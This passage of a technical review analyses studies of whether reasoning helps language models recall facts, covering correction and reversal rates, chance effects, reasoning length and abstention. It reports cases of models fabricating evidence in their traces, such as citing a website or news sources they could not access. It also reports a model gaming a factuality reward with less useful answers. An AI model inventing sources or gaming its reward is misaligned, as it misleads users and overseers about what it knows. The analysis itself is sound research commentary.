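Calderon and colleagues conclude that models' factual errors now come more from failing to recall stored facts than from not having stored them. That seems right for facts like these, although the different criteria for storage and recall exaggerate the contrast. It also depends on the model, since most of the facts that the two smallest Gemma models didn't know weren't stored.

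The last column shows gains but not losses. A fact that a model recalls directly stays in the second column even if the model gets it wrong with reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that some facts become unknown when reasoning is on. The net benefit is therefore smaller than the gains shown. Some of those gains must also be due to chance. A model that answers one of the four questions correctly 45% of the time will usually fail that question. Given another eight attempts in the same mode, though, it would pass about 26% of the time. Running each model twice with reasoning off would show how many facts seem to be recovered by chance.

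The experiment helps rule out varied guessing as the main explanation. Varied guesses would make it more likely that at least one of the eight answers is right, but not that nearly all of them are. In the models with reasoning training, reasoning made both more likely. In the three larger Gemma models, prompting for a chain of thought made it more likely that at least one answer was right but made the models less consistent, which looks like varied guessing. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The models differ in more than their reasoning training, but the contrast suggests that asking an ordinary model to think step by step may not improve its recall the way reasoning does in a model trained for it.

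### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but the gap in recall was much wider.

| Share of stored facts recalled | Directly | With reasoning added | Gain in points | Share of missing facts recovered |
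|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% | 20.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5, ordinary questions | 82.9% | about 95% | 12 | 70% |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | about 93% | 19 | 73% |

Reasoning added more points for rare facts and reversed questions, but these groups also had more missing facts to recover. Gemini 3 Pro recovered a smaller share of the missing rare facts than of the missing popular ones, and GPT-5 recovered about the same share whether questions were reversed or not. Calderon and colleagues take the larger point gains as evidence that reasoning targets weak points in recall. Reasoning does narrow the gaps between rare and popular facts and between the two question directions, but these results give little sign that it works better on facts that are hard to recall.

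Results on multiple-choice versions of the questions suggest that reversed questions are hard because of recall. When the right answer appeared among three wrong ones, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on ordinary ones, and the other four did about as well. The models could pick out the right answer but often couldn't produce it without the options.

### Settings, sources and abstentions

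Calderon and colleagues ran the models with reasoning training at their default settings. Their results show that these models recall more facts with reasoning than without it, but not whether they would recall more at higher effort. For the comparison without reasoning, the researchers set the effort or budget to zero. This doesn't reliably turn thinking off in Gemini 3 models, so some answers counted as direct may have followed a little hidden reasoning, which would make the gains look smaller than they are.

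All the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are especially likely to include in training data. Models may have stored far fewer of the facts found only in local newspapers or specialist journals. If so, reasoning would have fewer stored facts to recover and more opportunity to produce a plausible wrong answer.

Calderon and colleagues also excluded abstentions from the grade, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of right and wrong answers. A model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would score 100%. This rarely mattered, because the prompt asked for a short answer and the models nearly always gave one. But the experiment therefore can't show how reasoning affects whether a model abstains. The accuracy figures from Gekhman and colleagues and from Ma and Hewitt can't show this either, because they count only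 right answers.

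## Correct direct answers that reasoning overturns, and training to prevent it

Calderon and colleagues counted the facts that models recalled only with reasoning, but not the facts that reasoning made them lose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted both. They compared Qwen3 models' answers to each question with reasoning off and on. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, reasoning corrected a wrong direct answer on 11.74% of questions but overturned a correct one on 7.50%, so accuracy rose by only 4.24 points, from 52.18% to 56.42%.

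The table shows, for each model, the percentage of all questions on which reasoning corrected a wrong direct answer and the percentage on which it overturned a correct one. PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems.

| Corrected / overturned | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3 / 5.4 | 8.8 / 4.7 | 4.1 / 4.1 | 16.8 / 1.8 |
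| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 9.0 / 5.5 | 5.1 / 3.1 | 8.0 / 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 / 7.5 | 9.4 / 8.1 | 7.1 / 4.6 | 6.0 / 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5 / 6.8 | 9.0 / 7.9 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 5.0 / 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 7.6 | 7.1 / 4.4 | 5.0 / 1.1 |

On the factual sets, the losses offset at least 44% of the corrections, and all of them for the smallest model on PopQA. On GSM8K, the losses offset no more than 27%.

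The net gain from reasoning on TriviaQA shrinks from 6.9 points in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, because the largest model had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn. In the largest model, reasoning overturned a smaller share of right answers (10%, compared with 22% in the smallest) and corrected a larger share of wrong ones (26%, compared with 16%).

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly said Australia when it answered directly, but with reasoning on, it confused the island with British territories and said the United Kingdom. Wang and colleagues found that traces like this one often contain phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused", and they suggest that longer reasoning can amplify a model's uncertainty. But a model may also write "But wait" just before it corrects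 a mistake, so these phrases are evidence of harm only if they are less common in traces that end in a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues call these reversals "thinking-induced hallucination", but that term is too strong because their grading counts abstentions as wrong. If a model correctly answered "Australia" directly and then "I don't know" after reasoning, that would count as a reversal. Their figures therefore show how reasoning changes accuracy, but not how it changes the hallucination rate.

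### How many reversals could be chance

The tables compare one sampled answer per mode, and a model that is unsure of a fact can give different answers from one attempt to the next. Suppose it has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly without reasoning and *q* with it. The expected rates are then

overturned = average of *p*(1 − *q*)

corrected = average of (1 − *p*)*q*

The correction rate minus the overturning rate is the average of *q* − *p*, so chance doesn't inflate the net gain, but it can inflate both rates. If *p* and *q* are both 50%, reasoning makes no difference, yet it will seem to overturn a correct answer in a quarter of trials and correct a wrong one in another quarter.

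The TriviaQA result for Qwen3-8B could occur even if reasoning never lowered the chance of a right answer on any question. Suppose reasoning raises that chance from 50% to 61% on 38.5% of the questions, and the model always gets each remaining question right or always gets it wrong, with or without reasoning. If the model answered each question once in each mode, reasoning would be expected to correct a wrong direct answer on 11.7% of all questions and overturn a right one on 7.5%.

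A second run with reasoning off would show how much of the 7.5% is due to chance, as it would for the gains that Calderon and colleagues found. If the model answered about 7% of all questions correctly in the first run without reasoning but incorrectly in the second, the 7.5% would be no sign of harm. If that share were only 1%, reasoning would probably be responsible for most of the reversals.

Wang and colleagues' training data offer a partial test, because they sampled six direct answers and six answers with reasoning to each of 76,523 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-4B, they kept a question if direct answers were right at least five more times than answers with reasoning, or if all six answers with reasoning were right and no direct answer was. This left 5,660 questions, or 7.4%. If the two modes were equally likely to be right, a question would pass this filter at most 0.34% of the time,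 so chance could account for only about 260 of them. The two modes therefore do differ on thousands of questions. But the 5,660 include questions on which reasoning helped, so the total doesn't show how often it does harm.

The filter for Qwen3-8B was looser, requiring direct answers to lead by only three. A question with a 50% chance of being answered correctly in both modes would pass about 7% of the time, so more of that model's 5,721 questions may have passed by chance.

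### Studies that repeated a run

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B twice on GSM8K with identical settings, choosing the most likely token at every step. The outcome changed between runs on 2.0% of the original questions with reasoning off and 0.9% with reasoning on. Across all the wordings tested, about half the changes were from right to wrong. That means roughly 1% of direct answers would go from right to wrong even with reasoning off in both runs. Reasoning overturned about as many for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, so nearly all of those reversals could be chance.

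*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that hybrid models such as Qwen3-8B still do some reasoning on mathematics when their reasoning setting is off. Wang and colleagues' GSM8K results may therefore compare two kinds of reasoning rather than reasoning and direct answers.

These repeat rates vary widely between models and tasks, so they don't carry over to TriviaQA. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.4% of 4,116 outcomes changed between two runs of the same models on mixed tasks, with no changes for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For recall, Gekhman and colleagues sampled enough answers to identify the questions that reasoning reliably harms, but their published curves average over all questions.

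The kind of question also matters. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, compared answers given with and without reasoning on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions from a set known for requiring several steps. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning corrected a wrong direct answer on 10.9% of the questions and overturned a right one on 1.1%. For Hunyuan-7B, another small model, the figures were 20.5% and 7.5%. Qwen3-8B lost far fewer right answers here than on TriviaQA, perhaps because it could see the options and work towards one.

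The most careful repeat study is on mathematics. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) interrupted a small DeepSeek model's reasoning traces and found 379 points at which it already had the right answer. They then let it continue four times from each point. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but from 348 of the points the model kept the right answer in all four continuations.

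The losses also tended to recur on the same problems. For 12 of the points, the original trace ended with a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% from the others. If the original losses had been random, continuations from the 12 points should have kept the right answer about as often as the rest. Repeating both modes on the overturned TriviaQA questions would show whether recall losses also recur on the same questions.

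### MARGO: comparing traces with direct answers

Wang and colleagues' training method, MARGO, is a variant of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push for answer *i*, called its advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

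When developers train a reasoning model this way, every answer in the group normally follows a reasoning trace. A trace can then earn credit for being better than other traces even if the model would have done better answering directly. MARGO instead puts six answers with traces and two direct answers in each group. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and correct formatting adds 0.05.

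Let *μ*ₜ be the average reward with a trace, *μ*ₙ the average reward of direct answers, and *α* the share of the group with traces, here 0.75. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of a trace with reward *R* is

(*R* − *μ*ₜ) + (1 − *α*)(*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₙ)

The second part is negative when direct answers do better on that question. For example, suppose two of the six traces lead to the right answer:

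| Advantage | Traces only | Both direct answers right | Both direct answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace with a right answer | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.50 |
| Trace with a wrong answer | −0.67 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

A reasoning trace that reaches the right answer always receives some reward, but less if the model could have answered correctly without it. The penalty for a trace that reaches a wrong answer is larger if the model's direct answer was right.

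But the formula explains less than it seems to. The prompt determines whether the model reasons, so the model can't respond to the penalty by answering directly more often. Penalizing every trace for a question equally also tends to cancel out over many groups, because a model can't make everything it might write less likely. MARGO differs most clearly from ordinary GRPO when all six traces in a group are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such a group because no trace is better than average, but MARGO penalizes all six traces if the direct answers are right.

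Wang and colleagues tested MARGO on six factual question sets, including SimpleQA, and compared it with ordinary GRPO and with three methods that let the model answer some questions directly.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 20.29% | 25.72% |
| Always reasoning | 22.81% | 27.59% |
| Always reasoning, after ordinary GRPO | 23.31% | 27.92% |
| Always reasoning, after MARGO | 25.49% | 29.57% |
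| Always reasoning, after MARGO on random questions | 22.85% | not tested |
| Separate classifier chooses the mode | 21.49% | 26.63% |
| Model learns to choose from examples | 20.96% | 25.85% |
| Model learns to choose by reinforcement learning | 22.94% | 27.64% |

MARGO also reduced Qwen3-4B's overturned answers on the three sets where Wang and colleagues counted them. Reasoning traces didn't become consistently shorter, and scores on competition mathematics rose slightly.

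When Wang and colleagues replaced the 5,660 selected questions with the same number of random ones as a control, almost all of the gain disappeared. Ordinary GRPO on the selected questions gained at most half a point. So MARGO seems to need both the mixed groups and questions on which the two modes clearly differ. Finding those questions took more than 900,000 sampled answers per model.

Qwen3-8B's result on SimpleQA Verified, one of the six results, looks odd. Its accuracy there almost doubled, from 4.6% to 9.0%, but rose only from 5.0% to 5.8% on SimpleQA. Since the 1,000 verified questions come from SimpleQA, the model would need to have gained 44 right answers on those and lost about 10 on the other 3,326. Corrections to the reference answers might explain some of the discrepancy. Without SimpleQA Verified, MARGO's average gain over reasoning falls from 2.7 to 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B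 and from 2.0 to 1.5 for Qwen3-8B.

### Training models to search their memory

Ma and Hewitt argue that reasoning models are poor at searching their own memory because developers train them to reason mainly on mathematics and code. They therefore trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small penalty for bad formatting, so training could favor any kind of reasoning trace that led to correct answers.

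Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on. The gain on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces helped less, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA.

It isn't clear that the model learned to search better. Its traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the traces' content. In many cases where training fixed an answer, the model named the right answer earlier in the trace.

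Training can also improve recall when models answer without a reasoning trace. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models that answered directly. Accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA and by 13 to 16 on Natural Questions, but hardly changed on SimpleQA. The models and grading differ from Ma and Hewitt's, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But Ma and Hewitt did not use reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on direct answers, so better reasoning may explain little of their gain.

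Yang and colleagues found that training mostly made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce occasionally. After training, one or two attempts often did as well as 16 or 32 before it, and when the trained and untrained models each had 256 attempts, the difference mostly disappeared. As with MARGO, the choice of questions mattered. Training only on the roughly 18% of questions that the model had never got right in 128 attempts produced about 83% of the full gain. The model still occasionally answered these questions correctly during training, and the reward made those answers more likely.

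### Rewarding true statements

Other researchers reward the individual facts that a model states. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a trace before answering questions that need a long response, such as a request for a biography. If web searches supported *F* of the *T* statements in the response, the reward was

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* (if a judge preferred the response to the original model's)

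The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. Setting *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1 gave the best balance. The share of supported statements rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and their average number per response from 23.5 to 29.0. A separate judge preferred the new responses 54.4% of the time.

Without the third part, the model raised its score with less useful answers. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only precision and detail, 74.5% of statements were supported, but the judge preferred the new responses only 36.9% of the time. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

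These results provide little evidence about closed-book questions with one short answer. A model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date and include something it knows better, but a model asked for that date can only guess or abstain. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning and how much from the reward, because the original Llama model wrote no reasoning trace.

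Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, rewarded facts in the reasoning trace. A trace could earn up to one point for statements that Wikipedia supported, even if the final answer was wrong. This seems sensible because related facts can help a model recall an answer. The results on SimpleQA were mixed. A small DeepSeek model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 1.9% to 4.6%, but ordinary training on example answers reached 4.1%. For a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, the same measure fell from 5.2% to 4.6%. The reward also had an obvious gap, since it did not subtract points for false statements.

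### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning helps with some questions and hurts with others, a model could in principle reason only when it helps. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, picking the right answer whenever either mode produced one would give 63.9% accuracy, 7.5 points more than always reasoning. But this requires having both answers and knowing which is right. A method that chooses from the question alone can't exploit differences that are due to chance. In the invented case above, where reasoning never makes a correct answer less likely, the best such method is to always reason, so there is nothing to gain by choosing.

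Wang and colleagues tested three methods for choosing when to reason. The two that learned from labelled examples were less accurate than always reasoning. The one that used reinforcement learning was more accurate by at most about a tenth of a point, though it could still save computation by skipping some reasoning traces.

*DART* (2026) instead has a model write two direct drafts and reason only if they disagree. This is about as accurate as always reasoning and uses fewer tokens. Agreement is probably a weaker sign of correctness for recall, because a model can give the same wrong name every time. When Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 direct answers, accuracy barely improved.

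A model's confidence in its direct answer is also an imperfect guide to whether reasoning will help. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) tested this in *ThinkJev* on decisions with a fixed set of options, such as comparing dates or counting items. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on their multi-step decisions from 52.3% to 87.5%, but the decisions the model was least sure of were often not the ones that reasoning fixed. The problem could be worse for recall, since a model may be unsure because it never stored the fact.

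Ding and colleagues saved more computation by also letting the model stop reasoning once it was confident. Across all their test decisions, the model was 81.6% accurate, compared with 82.7% when it always reasoned in full, and used 72% as many reasoning tokens. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics. Even a rule that was given the right answer and stopped each trace at the best moment raised accuracy by only 1.8 points in one model and 2.5 in another, and none of the usable rules they tested improved accuracy while saving tokens.

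## Experiments that make models reason for longer

Switching reasoning on usually recovers more facts than it loses, but that doesn't tell us whether a model should reason for 300 tokens or 3,000. Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test of reasoning length, with 14 reasoning models and three sets of closed-book questions: 800 from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly look up ("highest hockey stadium in india"), and all 824 from FRAMES, many of which take several steps to answer.

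The researchers ran six models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3 mini, at different reasoning effort settings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro thinking budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. To make five small open models reason for longer, they appended "Wait" up to 12 times.

Accuracy mostly stayed flat when models reasoned for longer. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4's traces nearly tripled in length, and its accuracy rose by less than two points. On FRAMES, where longer reasoning can help most, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Each set has only 600 to 824 questions, so a change of a point or two could easily be chance, and these results rule out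 only large gains.

Wrong answers changed much more, and in most of the models where they changed, they went up:

| SimpleQA | How reasoning grew | Change in wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Over 8 times as long | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | Over +15 |
| o3-mini | Over 8 times as long | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Over 8 times as long | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger budget | Over +5 |
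| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | Over −12 |

### Where the new errors came from

To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions at two reasoning levels. For models that made more errors at the higher level, they took the questions that the model got wrong only at that level and checked whether it had answered correctly or abstained at the lower one. At the lower level, gpt-oss-20b had abstained on 95.0% of these questions in SimpleQA and on more than 85% in each of the other two sets.

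The remaining 5% were right answers that became wrong. Wrong answers rose by 25 points, so the answers to at least 25% of all questions must have become wrong, and at least 1.25% of all questions (5% of that 25%) must have gone from right to wrong. That is small compared with the 25-point rise, but it may be a large share of what the model knows, since Ma and Hewitt measured the same model's accuracy on SimpleQA at only 3.5%. As with the reversals on TriviaQA, some of these losses are probably due to chance, and new right answers may have offset them.

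Where longer reasoning reduced wrong answers, it did so mostly because the models abstained more often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer at high effort, it abstained in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in only 6.9%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, abstentions made up 88.8% of such cases. So longer reasoning mainly made some models more willing to answer and others less, while the number of facts they could recall stayed about the same.

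### How a guess becomes a certainty

One SimpleQA question asks what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and answered "I don't know".

At high effort, the model considered 2008 and 2004 before writing that AAAI had recognised him "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it recalled reading this, that his CV might list it, and finally that the 2005 list on the AAAI website "includes" him "indeed", though it had no access to a CV or a website. In between, it repeatedly wrote that it wasn't sure and that the user wanted an answer only if it was. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993. It also wrote several times in its reasoning that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct year.

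Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. As further evidence, they measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared in its traces. On SimpleQA, they first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer traces.

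These percentages show that much more text follows the wrong answer in high-effort traces, not that the model guesses sooner. If a high-effort trace is eight times as long as a low-effort one, 17.2% of it is about 1.4 times the length of the whole low-effort trace, so the wrong answer appears after roughly three times as many tokens. Recurrence is also weak evidence of bias, because a longer trace has more room to repeat anything. The researchers located only wrong answers, and if right answers recur just as often, repetition is a general feature of long traces.

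The example still shows a plausible way for an abstention to turn into an error. Once the model has written "2005" a few times, the trace contains what looks like evidence for 2005, though the model produced all of it. Researchers could test whether this text causes the final answer by deleting the invented support from a trace and checking whether the model goes back to abstaining.

### Why the first few hundred tokens help more

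Accuracy that stays flat as models reason for longer seems to conflict with the experiments that switch reasoning on and off. Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning on and off in six models that allow it, using each model's lowest reasoning setting as "on". For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, "off" means minimal effort, at which the researchers recorded an average of zero reasoning tokens.

| SimpleQA, off / on | Tokens when on | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
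|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% / 41.4% | 24.5% / 14.9% | 55.4% / 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0% / 22.1% | 82.4% / 40.6% | 2.6% / 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 58.3% / 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% / 25.9% | 37.5% / 46.3% | 39.5% / 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 19.1% / 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0% / 3.4% | 48.6% / 33.1% | 47.4% / 63.5% |

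Reasoning for a few hundred tokens, at low effort, doubled GPT-5's accuracy and cut its errors by two fifths compared with no reasoning. At high effort, which added a few thousand tokens, wrong answers rose by about 9 points to roughly 24%, while the F-score stayed near 52%. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 44%, so GPT-5 attempted about 12 more questions in every hundred than at low effort and got two or three more right. Its precision on attempted questions rose from 45% with no reasoning to 74% at low effort, then fell to about 65% at high effort.

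Both kinds of study can therefore be right. A short trace is often enough to recall a fact that is stored in the weights but hard to reach, and most of the facts the model still misses are ones it can't recall at any length. This fits the short traces in Ma and Hewitt's experiments, and Gekhman and colleagues' finding that filler stops helping beyond about 2,000 tokens.

GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers fell from 82% without reasoning to 41% at low effort, then rose above 55% at high effort. Someone who compared high effort with only one of the other two settings could therefore conclude either that reasoning reduces errors or that it increases them.

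The two Qwen models recalled no more facts with reasoning on, but they declined to answer far more often. Qwen3-8B attempted 81% of the questions without reasoning and 33% with it, yet its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Most of the questions it stopped answering must therefore have been ones it would have got wrong. Some reasoning made its answers much more reliable without improving its recall.

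### What else could explain the rise in errors

The instruction to answer "only when you are sure of it" could be one reason longer reasoning leads to more errors. It makes models abstain on many questions, which they may then answer wrongly when they reason for longer. Zhao and colleagues repeated the SimpleQA test without this instruction on GPT-5, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B. Longer reasoning still didn't consistently raise accuracy or reduce wrong answers.

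This is a good check on accuracy but a poor one on errors, because Qwen3-8B already got more than 90% of the questions wrong without the instruction, leaving almost no abstentions for longer reasoning to turn into wrong answers. GPT-5 mini provides better evidence on errors. It never received the instruction but abstained on 37% of questions at low effort, and its errors still rose by over 15 points. Longer reasoning can therefore increase errors without the instruction, but only if the model initially abstains on a fair number of questions.

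A more serious problem with the Gemini results is that a budget of 256 tokens often cut Gemini 2.5 Flash off before it had finished reasoning. In one example, the researchers asked what bond secured Jeffrey Epstein's release from a Florida jail in July 2006, for which the reference answer is $3,000. With 256 tokens, the summary of the model's reasoning ended with a plan to look for the amount, and the model answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished. According to the summary, CNN, the New York Times and court documents all gave the figure as $2 million, though the model had no search tool.

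The comparison that turned up the invented sources is between an interrupted trace and a complete one, so it doesn't show what happens when a model reasons for longer than it needs to. Gemini's gains in accuracy don't show this either. They exceeded six points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens and then stopped. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer even when the budget interrupted its reasoning. Asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier, it worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and named Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and named Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors that disappeared with the larger budget became right answers.

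Gemini 2.5 Flash also used little of its reasoning budget. In the runs without the abstention instruction, its traces averaged between 190 and 350 tokens, so these results provide almost no evidence about reasoning for thousands of tokens.

The results from the five open models have other weaknesses as evidence. The appended "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, which might make a model abstain more. That could be why R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's errors fell, though the other four models showed no such benefit. The researchers also ran these models with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to repeat words it has already used, and in a recall task one of those words may be the answer. The Qwen models, at least, answered so few SimpleQA questions correctly that their accuracy could hardly have fallen.

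Changing the effort setting produced the largest increases, but Kou and colleagues point out that it also changes a gpt-oss model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the question. Some of gpt-oss-20b's 25-point rise could come from those instructions rather than the extra tokens, if telling the model to reason hard also makes it more likely to answer. That would weaken the evidence that length itself causes errors, though it wouldn't matter to a user choosing a setting.

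### Harder questions draw longer traces

Zhao and colleagues asked the same questions at every level, so differences in difficulty can't explain their results. Difficulty is a problem when researchers instead sort a model's answers by trace length. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this problem can be in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They used 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and one in English. They sampled eight answers to each question and called a fact known if at least three quarters of the completed answers were right, and unknown if fewer than a quarter were.

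On the Arabic questions, gpt-oss-120B wrote an average of 210 reasoning tokens for known facts and 412 for unknown ones. Gemma-4-12B wrote 561 for known facts and 1,062 for unknown ones, while Qwen3.6-35B wrote about the same amount for both. In the first two models, longer traces would therefore be associated with wrong answers even if length had no effect on accuracy.

Aijaz and colleagues also report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This result mostly follows from their definition of an unknown fact as one the model nearly always gets wrong.

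Their more useful experiment ran gpt-oss-120B at three effort levels on 150,001 of the facts. These are the results for the Arabic questions that had enough completed answers at every level:

| gpt-oss-120B | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning tokens | 82 | 370 | 1,499 |
| Right | 17.9% | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| Wrong | 80.8% | 75.9% | 73.6% |
| Abstained | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

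Accuracy rose by six points with 18 times as many tokens, and most of the gain came from the first increase in reasoning effort. In English, the share of known facts rose from 21.2% to 23.2%, then fell to 22.9%. The high-effort figures are too favourable because the researchers left out the 49% of answers at that level that reached the 8,000-token limit. This affected unknown facts the most.

Aijaz and colleagues' table shows errors falling with longer reasoning, although they describe their result as pointing in the same direction as Zhao and colleagues' finding that more thinking brings more errors. The two results are still compatible, because gpt-oss-120B abstained on only 1.3% of these questions at low effort. With so few abstentions to turn into guesses, nearly every change had to be between a right answer and a wrong one, and longer reasoning helped a little with those.

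### Longer reasoning with a search tool

A model that can search can use facts that aren't stored in its weights. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with and without search on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each of which combines several obscure clues. To answer one of them, the model must name the animated film discussed in a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of a particular architecture medal.

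With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers connect this to their proof that extra computation can't add information about a fact beyond what the trained model already holds. The gain with search may come as much from finding more documents as from reasoning more about them, since a model that works for longer can also search more often.

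Reasoning can make a model less likely to use its tools. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require combining several documents, which it had tools to find and read. Giving it a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens made it more likely to answer without reading anything, by 6 percentage points on one set of questions, 25 on another and 43 on a third. The net drop in correct answers was 44, 67 and 73, respectively. The model seems to have reasoned from memory instead of reading, which is when Zhao and colleagues found longer reasoning least useful.

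### Several attempts in place of one long trace

Another way to use extra computation is to have a model answer the same question several times. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and took the most common one, accuracy again improved little. It did not change for o3-mini, and the largest gain was four percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. But the share of wrong answers fell in all five models they tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

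Most of the drop in errors again came from abstentions, which replaced 74% of the errors that GPT-5 mini stopped making on SimpleQA and 97% of those that Qwen3-8B stopped making. A likely reason is that a model that can't recall the fact guesses a different year each time, while "I don't know" is always the same answer and can win the vote. In the Mylopoulos case, a single long trace went through several years and settled on one, whereas separate attempts might have split the vote among them. For GPT-5 mini, extra computation raised errors when it went into one long trace and lowered them when it went into many short ones.

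A result that seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues also comes from separate attempts. In *Follow the Path*, earlier titled *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) fine-tuned ordinary models on about 3,900 reasoning traces from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. To keep the traces accurate, they gave the two reasoning models chains of facts from Wikidata that connected each question to its answer. They report that, after this training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its original version by 6 to 14 points on six question sets, with a gain of about 6 on SimpleQA.

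These gains are in pass@16, which counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. The "scaling" is in the number of attempts, and the traces used for training were shorter than ordinary ones from the same two models, averaging 767 tokens compared with 990. Zhang and colleagues describe pass@16 as an upper bound, because a user would still need some way to pick the right answer from the 16. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that voting is a poor way to do this, because a right answer that appears only once or twice in 16 attempts will usually be outvoted.

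### Invented terms and supplied facts

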